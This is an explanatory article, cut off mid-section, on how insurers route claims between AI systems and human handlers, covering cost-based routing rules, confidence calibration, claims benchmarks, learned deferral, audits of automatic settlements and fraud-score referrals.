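# Human review of AI-triaged insurance claims: override rates, hard cases and what handlers add

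## How insurance claims are handled and where AI comes in

An insurance claim is a request for payment under a policy after a loss. The insurer has to find out what happened, decide whether the policy covers it, put a price on the damage, and pay or refuse. For most of the industry's history, a claims handler (called an adjuster in the US) did this work by phone, letter and site visit. Insurers have since moved parts of the work to software, first to fixed rules and statistical models, and more recently to systems that read documents, assess photographs and hold a conversation.

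At many insurers, software now also sorts, or triages, claims. A model predicts how difficult, valuable or risky each claim will be, and the insurer uses this to decide who or what handles it. Some claims never reach a person, while on others a handler sees the AI's recommendation and can overrule it. Insurers commonly cite that handler as their safeguard against wrong recommendations, so it matters a good deal whether the handler catches them.

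### One claim, from the leak to the appeal

Suppose a pipe connector under a kitchen sink fails while the flat's owner is at work. By evening the laminate floor has lifted and two cabinets have swollen.

The owner first reports the damage, a step called the first notice of loss. The insurer needs the date, the address, a description, some photographs, and confirmation of whether the water is off. A chatbot can collect all of this, and voice systems are starting to. Insurance Times, a British trade magazine, reported in 2026 that the insurer Aviva planned to have a "virtual agent" handling simpler claims calls from start to finish by that summer. The owner's report also determines the claim's category, and a wrong category sends the file to the wrong team. One claims worker describes this problem in TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026).

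The insurer then checks the coverage. It checks whether the policy was in force that day, and whether it covers the floor and cabinets or only the owner's belongings, with a separate policy for the building. It also checks the excess, which is the first part of any loss and is borne by the owner. Simple rules can check dates and premiums. A language model can find the relevant clauses in the policy and set them beside the owner's account of the loss.

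Disputes over water claims are often entirely about the cause of the loss. Home policies typically cover a sudden escape of water and exclude slow seepage and wear. The plumber's invoice may establish the cause, or old staining at the back of the cabinet may suggest months of dripping. An AI system can read the invoice and check the photographs for staining, but photographs don't show what is behind a cabinet that nobody has moved, so the insurer may send someone to look. If the connector was defective, the insurer can pay the owner and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or installer, which is called subrogation. Models can pick out the claims where subrogation looks worth trying.

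Someone then values the damage by adding up the cost of the laminate, two cabinets and labour, then subtracting the excess and perhaps an amount for age. TechSpot lists software that estimates repair costs from photographs or video and processes uploaded receipts. In injury claims, similar tools summarise medical files that can run to hundreds of pages. A fraud model may also score the claim during this process, and can rescore it as each new document arrives.

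The insurer now pays in full, pays in part or denies the claim. Partial payment also causes many disputes. For example, an insurer might pay for the cabinets and the kitchen floor but refuse to replace the matching laminate in the hall.

A policyholder who disagrees with a decision can ask the insurer to review it and, if that fails, take the dispute outside the company. In Britain, they would usually go to the Financial Ombudsman Service next. In the United States, they may complain to the state insurance department or sue. AI can summarise the file and draft a reply at this stage too, though the file may have changed since the first decision because people who appeal often send new evidence.

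What a human reviewer can do depends partly on the kind of AI system involved. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described three kinds at an August meeting of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). (NAIC, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, represents American state insurance regulators.) Predictive AI scores, ranks or flags, as in triage. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of a plumber's report, and can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps and can act on other systems, for example by updating a record or moving a claim forward. A handler can ignore a poor score, but Imsirovic warned that one error in an agentic system can set off others before a person can step in.

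### The three routes

The first route is automatic settlement, or straight-through processing, in which a claim goes from notice to payment with no human decision. A claim for one ruined cabinet door, with a clear photograph and a receipt, would be a natural candidate. Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the New York insurer's annual report to the US securities regulator, describes a claims bot, AI Jim, that pays some claims in as little as two seconds.

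On the second route, a handler sees the AI's output and then decides the claim. The output may be a full recommendation (pay this amount, deny for this reason) or only a summary and an estimate. On the third route, called a fraud referral, the claim goes to investigators because a score or a handler has flagged it as possible fraud. A referred claim may still turn out to be honest.

A claim can change route. For example, a handler who notices the wrong date on a receipt can refer the claim to investigators, who can send it back for payment if they find nothing. A single fraud model can also send some claims to investigation and low-risk ones to a fast track. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, report that insurers use AI for both purposes.

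Lemonade says its bot hands a claim to a person when the bot has no authority to settle it or has identified a concern. An authority limit is a rule that the company sets in advance. It differs from deferral, which researchers use to mean passing a claim to a person because the AI is expected to do worse on it. A limit on the amount, for instance, would catch large claims whether or not they are hard. It may therefore send a person a £20,000 claim that is quite easy because the cause is plain, but not a £400 claim that is very hard because the staining is ambiguous.

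The bot then assigns the claim to a handler based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. Lemonade says the bot has already done "much of the heavy lifting" by then, and presents this as a benefit to customers, which it may well be. But the handler on the second route also starts from a file that the AI has partly assembled. If the summary leaves out the plumber's remark about a sudden failure, the handler may never learn about it.

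### Scores, recommendations, decisions and overrides

A score is a number or a grade. The fraud model might give the kitchen claim 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score doesn't affect how the claim is handled until someone sets a threshold, say 0.6, above which claims go to investigators.

A recommendation proposes an action, such as paying £1,900 for the cabinets and the kitchen floor and nothing for the hall. A decision commits the insurer, through a payment or a letter of denial. On the automatic route, the recommendation becomes the decision without human review, although people chose the thresholds and limits beforehand.

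An override is a handler's decision that differs from the AI's recommendation on the same claim. Suppose the handler finds that the manufacturer no longer makes the laminate, decides that the policy therefore covers the hall as well, and pays £2,600. That is an override in the customer's favour. A handler who cut the payment to £1,200, or changed it by mistake, would also have overridden the AI. The override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that handlers change.

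A reversal on appeal happens later than an override and usually involves someone other than the original handler. If the AI had recommended denial because of the staining and the handler had agreed, the owner might have appealed with a fuller report from the plumber, and the ombudsman might have told the insurer to pay. That would count as one reversal and no override. If the handler had instead rejected the AI's advice and paid at once, there would have been one override and nothing to appeal. The appeal reversal rate is the share of appealed denials that are later overturned, so it leaves out everyone who did not appeal. Neither rate includes claims that the AI pays in full without review.

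The same arrangement appears outside insurance, wherever an organisation has more cases than its staff can read. A benefits agency can check an application against tax records and then approve it, pass it to a caseworker or send it to a fraud unit, and the applicant can appeal a refusal to a tribunal. Lenders approve many applications on a credit score, send the doubtful ones to an underwriter and hold back those that look like identity theft. A card issuer sorts payments in the moment after a customer taps a card, and its analysts later review those the model flagged. The stakes, the time available and the evidence that comes back all differ a great deal (a lender learns whether a borrower repaid, while an insurer may never learn whether a paid claim was honest). But in each case a model sorts, a person reviews some of the output, and someone has to work out whether the review helped.

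### How far use has gone

Lemonade, which sells renters, homeowners, pet, car and life cover, is near the most automated end of the range. It states that at 31 December 2025 its bot took the first notice of loss without human intervention 96% of the time, and that roughly 55% of its claims were automated from start to finish. The 96% is much less striking than the 55%, because taking a report requires no judgment about cover or money. If every fully automated claim began with the bot, the bot took the report and a person came in afterwards in about four claims in ten. Small losses are the easiest to automate, so the automated share of the money paid out is probably below 55%. These are the company's own figures, and they are a poor guide to the average insurer because Lemonade was built around automation.

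Insurance Times surveyed 250 professionals in the third quarter of 2025. 38% were using AI in the claims process, another 38% were testing or piloting it, 13% planned to use it and 8% had no plans to. The percentages do not distinguish between tools that tidy up call notes and systems that pay people.

American regulators have run more precise surveys. Through the NAIC, groups of states used their legal powers of examination to survey car insurers in 2021, home insurers in 2022–23 and health insurers in 2025. Cole and colleagues compare the results and report that 80% of car insurers, 60% of home insurers and 54% of health insurers were using AI in claims, planning to, or exploring it. Those totals somewhat overstate actual use, since exploring can mean a research project. For home insurance, *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) puts use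 in claims at 54%.

Among 194 home insurers, Gaffney counts 44 using AI for triage, 44 for subrogation and 36 for evaluating images of damage. Only two used it to determine settlement amounts, and a couple were researching its use in approving or denying claims. Car insurers had gone further. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* quotes regulators' counts showing that 96 companies used AI as an information resource for adjusters, 58 to assign claims, 55 to evaluate images and 50 to determine settlement amounts, but only nine to approve claims and none to deny them. More car insurers than home insurers used AI to determine settlement amounts, probably because car parts have catalogue prices while kitchens vary from house to house.

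Health insurers also favour AI for approvals over denials. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covers 93 companies and includes prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement to a treatment before the patient receives it. For individual health plans, 52 companies reported AI for approving requests and nine for denying them, counting planned and experimental uses as well as working systems. For the same type of plan, 29 reported automatic decisions on claims that did not look fraudulent.

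In its surveys, the NAIC also asked how much each model leaves to people. An automated model acts without human intervention, an augmenting model suggests an answer to the person deciding, and a supporting model supplies information without suggesting an answer. In home insurance, according to Gaffney, over 60% of the models for triage and subrogation augmented human decisions, and over 60% of the image models supported them. Most models that referred claims for fraud investigation also augmented decisions. Cole and colleagues likewise find across the surveys that AI in claims and fraud detection more often augments or supports a person than replaces one.

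The surveys are decent evidence of how insurers classify their own systems, but weaker evidence of how handlers use them. An image model classed as "supporting" a decision may still provide the only repair estimate the handler sees. The car and home surveys are also old for this technology, and both left out simpler statistical models that the health survey counted, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

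Generative AI has spread since then. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries were using it, though most were at the proof-of-concept stage. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a law firm's summary of the results, add that 64% of the uses were internal and that insurers were reluctant to let agentic systems act without oversight, with a "human in the loop" remaining a core principle. However, Marshall, in *Spotlight*, a sponsored article in the trade press, cites a 2024 survey by the firm RDT in which only 40% of respondents thought a human in the loop was critical to the business in automated workflows, and 15% thought it unimportant.

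Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that when he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has not seen much documentation to support it. He thinks an insurer should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process.

Twelve states have been piloting a questionnaire for examining insurers' AI. The August 2026 draft in the NAIC papers includes questions about whether a human is in the loop for systems that directly affect consumers, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The draft's count of models with direct consumer impact covers those that augment or automate decisions about consumers. An insurer that classes its photo-estimating model as only supporting decisions could therefore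 leave it out, even if handlers adopt its estimates unchanged.

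## Deciding which claims the AI settles and which go to a person

An insurer can give some types of claim to the AI and others to handlers, so comparing their error rates on each type is more useful than comparing their overall averages. Whichever has the lower average, the AI may do better than handlers on cabinet doors and much worse on stained floors.

### Triage as an allocation problem

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats triage as a problem of allocating a fixed budget of human effort across a set of cases. On each case x, the algorithm has an expected error g(x), and human review has an expected error f(x, k), where k is the effort spent, such as the minutes taken or the number of people who look at the case. The organisation chooses which cases the algorithm handles alone and how to divide the human effort among the rest to minimise the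 total expected error.

If people give equal effort to every case they review, the organisation can divide the cases by ranking them. For each case, it subtracts the algorithm's expected error from the person's expected error at that level of effort. The cases with the largest differences go to the algorithm. The organisation tries different cut-off points in the ranking and keeps the one with the lowest total error.

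Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of getting a claim for one cabinet door wrong and a handler has a 3% chance. That claim should go to the AI. Now suppose the AI has a 30% chance of error on two other claims, one involving old staining behind the cabinet and the other a disputed injury. A handler has a 12% chance of error on the staining claim and a 28% chance on the injury claim. Although the AI is equally likely to be wrong about both, giving the staining claim to a handler reduces the chance of error by 18 percentage points, while giving them the injury claim reduces it by only 2.

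Letting the AI settle some claims also gives handlers more time for the rest. With 1,000 minutes of handler time and 100 claims, each claim gets ten minutes. If the AI settles 60 of them, the other 40 get 25 minutes each, which may be long enough to phone a claimant's plumber.

Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They trained a neural network on doctors' grades to decide whether each patient needed a specialist. They treated the grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion as the correct answer. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of images, and the network was wrong on about 4% when it handled every image. The best split between doctors and the network lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

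So full automation was not the best choice, even though the network was better than the doctors. One reason is that the doctors were less likely than the network to make an error on about 5% of the images, and the researchers could partly predict which ones. The other is that automating the easy images freed doctors to give several opinions on each remaining one.

Ranking cases by the network's own uncertainty alone gave better results than sending every case to the algorithm or every case to the doctors. Using two extra networks, trained to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors' disagreements, worked better still. Ranking by the true errors worked much better again, but nobody knows those in advance.

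The researchers also considered an organisation that regards a machine's error as worse than a person's, and so weights machine errors much more heavily. It could still automate some cases, because the network made no errors on the 35% of images it was most certain about. The extra networks raised that share to 44%. On a second set of images with noisier grades, the error-free share was smaller.

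These percentages describe a 2019 image classifier and can't be used to estimate how large the gain would be in claims. The argument still applies if handlers and the AI tend to fail on different claims and the insurer can tell in advance which. Human review has an advantage in insurance because handlers can gather evidence that isn't in the file, whereas the doctors had only the photograph. But in the main test the doctors graded without seeing the network's answer, while handlers usually see the AI's recommendation first, which may lead them to make the same mistake.

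### A routing rule

The eye test counted every error equally. In claims, errors have different costs and so does avoiding them. Let p be the probability that the AI's recommendation on a claim is wrong, h the probability that a handler would get such a claim wrong, c the cost of a review and L the cost of a mistake. Settling the claim automatically costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs c + hL, because the insurer pays for the handler's time and still bears the handler's mistakes. Automation is cheaper when pL is less than c + hL, and dividing by L gives the rule:

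p < h + c/L

Suppose a review costs £40 and handlers get 4% of claims wrong. If a mistake costs £200, letting the AI settle the claim is cheaper than a review as long as the AI's error probability is below 4% plus 40/200, or 24%. That limit falls to 8% if a mistake costs £1,000 and to 4.4% if it costs £10,000, so on very large claims the AI has to be nearly as reliable as the handler.

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) use a more general version of this comparison, which they describe as standard in research on when a classifier should abstain. Their test uses a model that predicts when river water will be too warm for salmon.

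For the two claims compared earlier, the easy one for £20,000 and the hard one for £400, the rule gives the opposite result to a cap on the amount. The limit for the easy claim is 4.2%, so the AI should settle it if its error probability is 1%. If a handler's error probability on the hard claim is 10%, the limit is 20%, and a handler should decide it if the AI's error probability is 35%. The cap has one advantage. It doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of p, so if the AI's confidence score is badly wrong, the insurer won't lose £20,000 at a time.

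Ambiguous claims raise h, because competent handlers disagree on them even with the full file. Long queues and tired handlers raise it too. If h is 30% on an ambiguous claim and a mistake costs £1,000, the limit rises to 34%, and an AI with a one-in-three chance of error would still fall just within it. *MPD²-Router* (2026) makes the same point about eye screening, that a system has to consider whether the person is likely to improve the outcome as well as whether the model is unsure.

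Sending a group of cases to people raises accuracy only if the people are more accurate than the model on that group. For the days that Yu and colleagues' system sent to review, reviewers had to be right more than about 93% of the time to improve on the model. Simulated reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, and those who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

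### Why wrongful denials cost more

So far L has been one number per claim, but a mistaken payment and a mistaken denial cause different losses. If the insurer wrongly pays £1,000 for a floor that had been rotting for years, it loses about £1,000. If it refuses a valid claim for the same amount, the customer loses the £1,000 and may have to live with the damaged floor or borrow to replace it. In health insurance, the patient may go without treatment. The insurer may then face an appeal, a complaint to the regulator or a lawsuit, and in some American states a court can award damages well above the value of the claim if the insurer acted in bad faith.

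Much of this cost falls outside the insurer's accounts. When a customer gives up after a wrongful denial, the insurer notices no loss and may even count the denial as a saving. An insurer that sets L from its own losses alone will therefore automate too many denials. However, wrongful payments come out of other customers' premiums, and people who discover an easy automatic payment may try to get more. That is a good reason to keep L above zero for payments, but it does not make the two mistakes equally serious.

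When wrongful denials and wrongful payments have different costs, the two kinds of decision can need very different limits for automation. Suppose a wrongful denial costs £10,000, a wrongful payment costs £1,000, a review costs £40, and handlers are wrong 4% of the time in either direction. If the AI proposes a denial with error probability p, automating it has an expected cost of 10,000p. If a handler reviews it, they can make a £10,000 mistake only if the claim is valid, which has probability p, and otherwise can only make a £1,000 one. The expected cost of review is 40 + 0.04 × (10,000p + 1,000(1 − p)), so automation is cheaper only when p is below about 0.8%. For a proposed payment, the same calculation gives a limit of about 32%, partly because review creates a small chance that the handler will wrongly refuse a valid claim.

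Yu and colleagues find a similar gap in the river task. They treat missing a dangerous day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, a review is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1% for a day that the model calls safe, or above 33% for one that it calls dangerous. A single confidence cut-off for all recommendations cannot produce both limits. The pattern also fits the regulators' surveys, in which insurers reported using AI to approve claims far more often than to deny them.

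### Calibration

The rule needs p for each claim, which usually comes from the AI's own confidence. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) calls a model well calibrated when predictions made with probability p are correct about that share of the time. For example, a well-calibrated AI is right on about 95% of the claims where it reports 95% confidence. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, and language models add a further difficulty because they can express confidence in words as well as numbers.

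Overconfidence costs the insurer money. Suppose the AI reports 95% confidence on a claim where a mistake costs £1,000. The implied error rate of 5% is below the 8% limit, so the AI settles the claim without review. If the true error rate on such claims is 15%, each one costs the insurer £150 on average, when a review would have cut the expected cost to £80.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, which asked questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of a development set and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability on new cases, assuming human reviewers are right 90% of the time, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet's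 stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, which gives little basis for choosing which ones to review. Gemini-3.1-Pro reported only five distinct confidence values and could meet the target only if people reviewed every case.

The share of decisions an organisation can automate varies widely between tasks. In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) reports that a small calibrated model could handle 76% of decisions about business documents, such as invoices and support tickets, at 95% accuracy. None of the five general language models tested could handle any decisions at that standard because of how they reported confidence, although the best was nearly as accurate overall (91.1% against 93.0%). Jothi built both the model and the test documents, so another firm's paperwork may give a lower figure.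 *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that only about 11% to 20% of automated grades for student answers could be accepted automatically with a 5% error allowance. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) simulated prior authorisation using 10,000 hospital records and could route only 3% of cases automatically at 93% accuracy, or 8% at 86%.

These studies also conflict on whether a language model's stated confidence is useful. It was the best calibrated of the signals tested in the grading study, but useless for automation in Jothi's study, so an insurer has to test the signal on its own claims.

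To check the AI's reported confidence, the insurer takes settled claims that weren't used to build the model, groups them by that confidence, and counts how many recommendations in each group were right. If the AI is right on 85% of the claims where it reports 95%, the insurer can relabel 95% as 85%. This relabelling alone may give most of the available benefit. In the river test, Yu and colleagues built an error predictor from six kinds of signal, and it ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did. But it did worse overall (0.567 review units per day against 0.416, where lower is better), because the original model was already well calibrated. Across 12 other models, the six signals did no better on average than simply recalibrating the model's confidence. The predictor helped a great deal on a deliberately overconfident model, where it cut the daily figure from 1.478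 to 0.566.

The cut-off needs to be tested on claims that weren't used to choose it. Chatrath and colleagues chose each cut-off on half the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. When they aimed exactly at the reliability target, only 46% of the cut-offs passed the statistical test on the new cases, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher.

Confidence is also less dependable when conditions change. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data, such as a make of boiler the insurer has rarely seen, from uncertainty caused by missing context, such as a jump in repair prices after a storm. In tests on film ratings, Doku measured confidence by the number of past ratings. Dropping the least certain predictions steadily reduced the error for new users. When the test period came later than the training period, dropping them reduced the error only until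 about a tenth were removed, and then increased it. Disagreement among several copies of the model was a better warning sign, though still imperfect. An insurer's AI could therefore be confident but wrong about a common type of claim if its thousands of past examples are all out of date.

### How well current models decide claims

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, provides the best direct evidence on error rates in claims. It contains 3,780 invented claims covering motor, property, critical illness and medical insurance. Claims experts and language models extracted rules from policies, laws and professional practice, and experts set out how the rules combine into a decision. A language model then wrote the claim files, so each has a known correct answer. The claims are grouped into 375 families, each with a base claim and variants that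 change a few facts.

The researchers tested six models on whether each claim was payable and, if so, for how much. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | Pay or deny | Pay or deny, medical claims only | Decision and amount | Every rule in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80 | 74 | 70 | 37 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 15 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79 | 70 | 73 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77 | 72 | 69 | 27 |
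| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77 | 72 | 65 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74 | 65 | 48 | 15 |

All six models were least accurate on medical claims. The gap between categories can be wide. Kimi-K2.6 was right on 87% of motor claims and 70% of medical ones. An insurer that set one limit for all claims based on overall accuracy would review too many motor claims and too few medical ones.

The benchmark divides each decision into three steps: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers it. Every model was least accurate on the second step, scoring between 70% and 76%. Disputes over water claims, such as the kitchen one, also tend to depend on what happened and why.

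Depending on the model, the AI reached the right final decision but misjudged at least one rule in 48% to 67% of all cases. Some of these errors were harmless, because a claim that fails on two grounds is still correctly denied if the AI spots only one. They matter more when the facts change, for example when the customer sends a new plumber's report. Models that had been right about the original claim got the altered version wrong 29% to 40% of the time when the changed fact should have altered the answer at one of the three steps.

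Four claims experts decided about a tenth of the claim families without seeing the answers. They were right on 96.8% of payment decisions, 96.3% of amounts, and 97.6% of decisions about the event and its cause, which was the step where the models did worst. This kind of difference makes it worthwhile to split the work between the AI and a person.

The gap between experts and models is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The experts had the text of the individual rules, while the models decided payments from the claim file without it. Experts also helped design the logic that produced the correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that invented files are tidier than real ones, which have missing pages and conflicting statements. It isn't clear whether messier files would hurt the models or the handlers more.

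All six models also trail the best systems of late 2026, and several are small, cheap versions. Even GPT-5.6-Sol scored below Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 in Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits. A better model would very likely score higher, so the figures are most useful for showing where mistakes concentrate.

The best model was wrong on about 20% of decisions and experts on about 3%. If a review costs £40, the routing rule makes automating every claim cheaper than having people review them all only when a mistake costs less than about £240, so these models were far from full automation. The averages include many claims that are easy for the AI, so people may not need to review every larger claim. But the benchmark doesn't measure the models' confidence, so it doesn't show how many of those easy claims an insurer could safely identify.

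### Learned deferral

The routing rule uses separate estimates of the AI's error and the handler's error. Learned deferral instead trains a system on past cases to decide when to pass a case to a person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the training data contain each case, its correct answer and the person's answer. The system is penalised when it decides a case wrongly or defers to a person who was wrong. Deferring can also carry a fixed penalty for the person's time. A system trained this way should learn to keep the claims that both would get right and to pass on those where the handlers' greater accuracy outweighs the fixed penalty.

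*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several experts with different fees. The system picks whoever has the lowest expected cost and decides what extra information to buy for that person. An insurer could use a similar system to choose between a general handler and a plumbing specialist, and to decide whether to pay for a site visit first.

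Better training can't remove one limit of deferral. Pugnana and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer depends on two facts. The AI has only one of them and the person has only the other, so each is right half the time. A system that picks one of the two to decide is also right only half the time, however well it picks, while one that combines the facts is always right. In the kitchen claim, the AI might have records showing that this make of connector often splits, while the handler has heard from the plumber that the leak was sudden. Their alternative, Learning to Ask, requests information from the person, up to a set budget, and feeds it into a second model. An insurer might ask a handler to get one photograph from behind the cabinet, then run the claim again.

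Learned deferral also needs data that a claims department may not have. The data must show how handlers would perform on all kinds of claims, including those the AI now settles alone, and must include the correct answers, which handlers' past decisions don't always supply. Learned deferral also won't necessarily beat a simple cut-off. In the river test, two versions of it incurred losses of 1.048 and 1.310 review units a day, compared with 0.416 for the plain confidence rule. Yu and colleagues used simplified versions of the methods and trained them on only 707 days with simulated experts, so this is weak evidence against the approach, but it is still a good reason for an insurer to try the plain rule first.

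### Auditing the claims that nobody reviews

Once the AI settles a claim, no handler looks at it, so the insurer loses its usual way of finding out that p was wrong. Most complaints about automatic settlements come from people who were paid too little, since someone who was paid £600 too much has no reason to call. Customer satisfaction could therefore stay high for a long time while the AI systematically overpays.

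An insurer can find claims the AI wrongly settled by auditing a random sample of automatic settlements. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) recommends monitoring any straight-through claims process for patterns of error, unequal effects on different groups, and borderline claims that the AI should not have settled. The sample has to be random because an insurer that checks only odd-looking claims will miss the mistakes the AI made with high confidence, which look normal.

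A small audit can be informative. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At £40 a claim, the checks cost £12,000. If they check 400 and find eight errors, the rate is probably between about 1% and 4%.

An average error rate over all automatic claims can still mislead, because the routing rule concerns the claims near the limit. Suppose the limit is 8% and the audit finds an overall error rate of 2%. The claims that only just qualified might have an error rate of 15%, with thousands of simple claims bringing the average down. It therefore makes sense to sample more heavily just inside the cut-off, among expensive claims and among any automatic denials, and then to weight the results to get a fair overall figure. Doku recommends checking each band of confidence for inversions, where a more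 confident band is less accurate than the one below it. Moving the cut-off can't fix an inversion, so an insurer that finds one needs a better confidence score.

Auditors should decide each claim before they see what the AI did. They should record the cause of loss and the policy terms they relied on as well as the amount, because *InsClaimBench* shows that the amount alone is not enough. For some claims they will also need more evidence than the AI had, perhaps from a call to the plumber, because auditors who reread the same summary will tend to repeat the AI's mistake. Audits will still miss a few errors, including dishonest claims with good paperwork.

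The insurer has to repeat the audit whenever the system or the claims change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields, and that a supplier's update can alter both a model's answers and its calibration. A cut-off that was safe before an update may not be safe afterwards, even if the new model is more accurate on average. The same auditors can recheck a random sample of the claims that handlers decided, so the insurer can measure h instead of guessing it.

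## Using fraud scores to refer claims for investigation

The routing rule depends on how likely the AI is to make an error, and a dishonest claimant can make an error look unlikely. A staged leak with a tidy invoice resembles the easy claims that the AI settles without human review. Insurers therefore often score claims for fraud separately.

### How insurers build a score

Insurers usually train fraud models on the results of past investigations. Staff flag some claims as suspicious, investigators look into them, and a model trained on the results picks out the next suspicious claims. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) calls this loop the fraud detection cycle. The model might detect, for instance, that fraud is more common when someone bought the policy a few weeks before the loss.

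Few claims ever get a label. The motor insurer in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) had a couple of million claims over a few years. It formally investigated less than 1% of claims each year, and fewer than half of those investigations ended in a fraud label. Some labels are also uncertain. According to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), the Norwegian insurer Fremtind has a separate class for claims where the suspicion is strong but the evidence is too weak to report.

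Organised fraud may leave no sign in any single claim, so insurers also look for links between claims. The motor insurer connected each claim to the brokers, loss experts and garages involved. If a garage appears in several confirmed frauds, the next claim it handles can then score higher. In the kitchen claim, the insurer might notice that the same plumber has reported sudden leaks in eleven flats in one block. But a faulty batch of connectors would produce the same pattern without any fraud.

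A model can also look for anomalies, which doesn't require any confirmed frauds. In *Applications of Machine Learning to the Identification of Anomalous ER Claims*, Crawford and Petela (2022) worked with a Texas health insurer to find emergency rooms that bill for more serious treatment than the patient needed. Each claim has a severity code from 1 to 5, and its anomaly score is the share of comparable claims with a code at least as high. If a claim for a sprained ankle has code 5 and only 3% of comparable claims do, its score is 0.03. A low score is suspicious but doesn't prove overbilling, since a few patients with sprained ankles really are very ill.

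Crawford and Petela also trained a model on 20,086 claims that reviewers had checked, to predict how much money each review would save. Reviewing the top 10% of claims by predicted saving cut payments by $21.6 million, compared with $15.4 million for the top 10% by billed amount. The advantage shrank from 40% to 12% when reviewers checked half the claims. For some claims the saving was negative because the reviewer decided the insurer should pay more, and an insurer that ranks its queue by predicted saving will put those claims last.

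The insurer may set the referral cut-off according to how many files its investigators can handle. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also delays more honest claims.

### Why investigators clear most referrals

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims and 2% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The table compares this insurer with one that uses the same model but has a 10% fraud rate.

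| | 2% fraudulent | 10% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims referred | 160 | 800 |
| Honest claims referred | 490 | 450 |
| All referrals | 650 | 1,250 |
| Share that investigators should clear | 75% | 36% |

At the first insurer, investigators who make no mistakes will clear three referrals in four, because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one. The model is exactly as good as the second insurer's, though a manager might conclude from the cleared referrals that it is poor. It is useful because a referred claim has about a 25% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 2% for claims in general and 0.4% for claims the model does not refer.

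Clearing a referral overrides the flag, and override rates depend on the mix of cases as well as on the quality of the AI and its reviewers. Comparing clearance rates between, say, travel and motor claims therefore makes little sense without some idea of how common fraud is in each. A target for the clearance rate could also do harm. The first insurer could raise its cut-off until the model caught only 50% of fraud and flagged 1% of honest claims. Investigators would then clear about 49% of referrals, which looks much better, but the insurer would pay another 60 fraudulent claims. Investigators under pressure to clear fewer files could also meet the target by accusing honest people.

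In practice, the clearance rate doesn't measure honesty exactly either. Some cleared claims will be frauds that nobody could prove.

The clearance rate doesn't measure how delays affect the 490 honest claimants. If each investigation takes three weeks, they wait a total of about 28 years. Suppose that catching a fraud saves £3,000 and an investigation costs £400. Catching the 160 frauds saves £480,000 and the 650 investigations cost £260,000, which leaves £220,000, or about £450 for each honest claimant. If the delay costs them more than that on average, the referrals do more harm than good, even though the insurer makes a profit. Someone who can't use their kitchen for three weeks could easily lose more than £450. The insurer can reduce the harm by paying the undisputed part of a claim at once.

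### Selective labels and random investigation

Insurers can confirm fraud only in claims that someone has investigated, so a fraud model's training data depend on earlier referrals, including the model's own. This is known as the selective labels problem. *Why AI fraud tools could cause claim risks* (Rasmussen, 2026) cites the £233 million of suspected claims fraud that Aviva detected in 2025. That total also depends partly on how hard Aviva looked for fraud.

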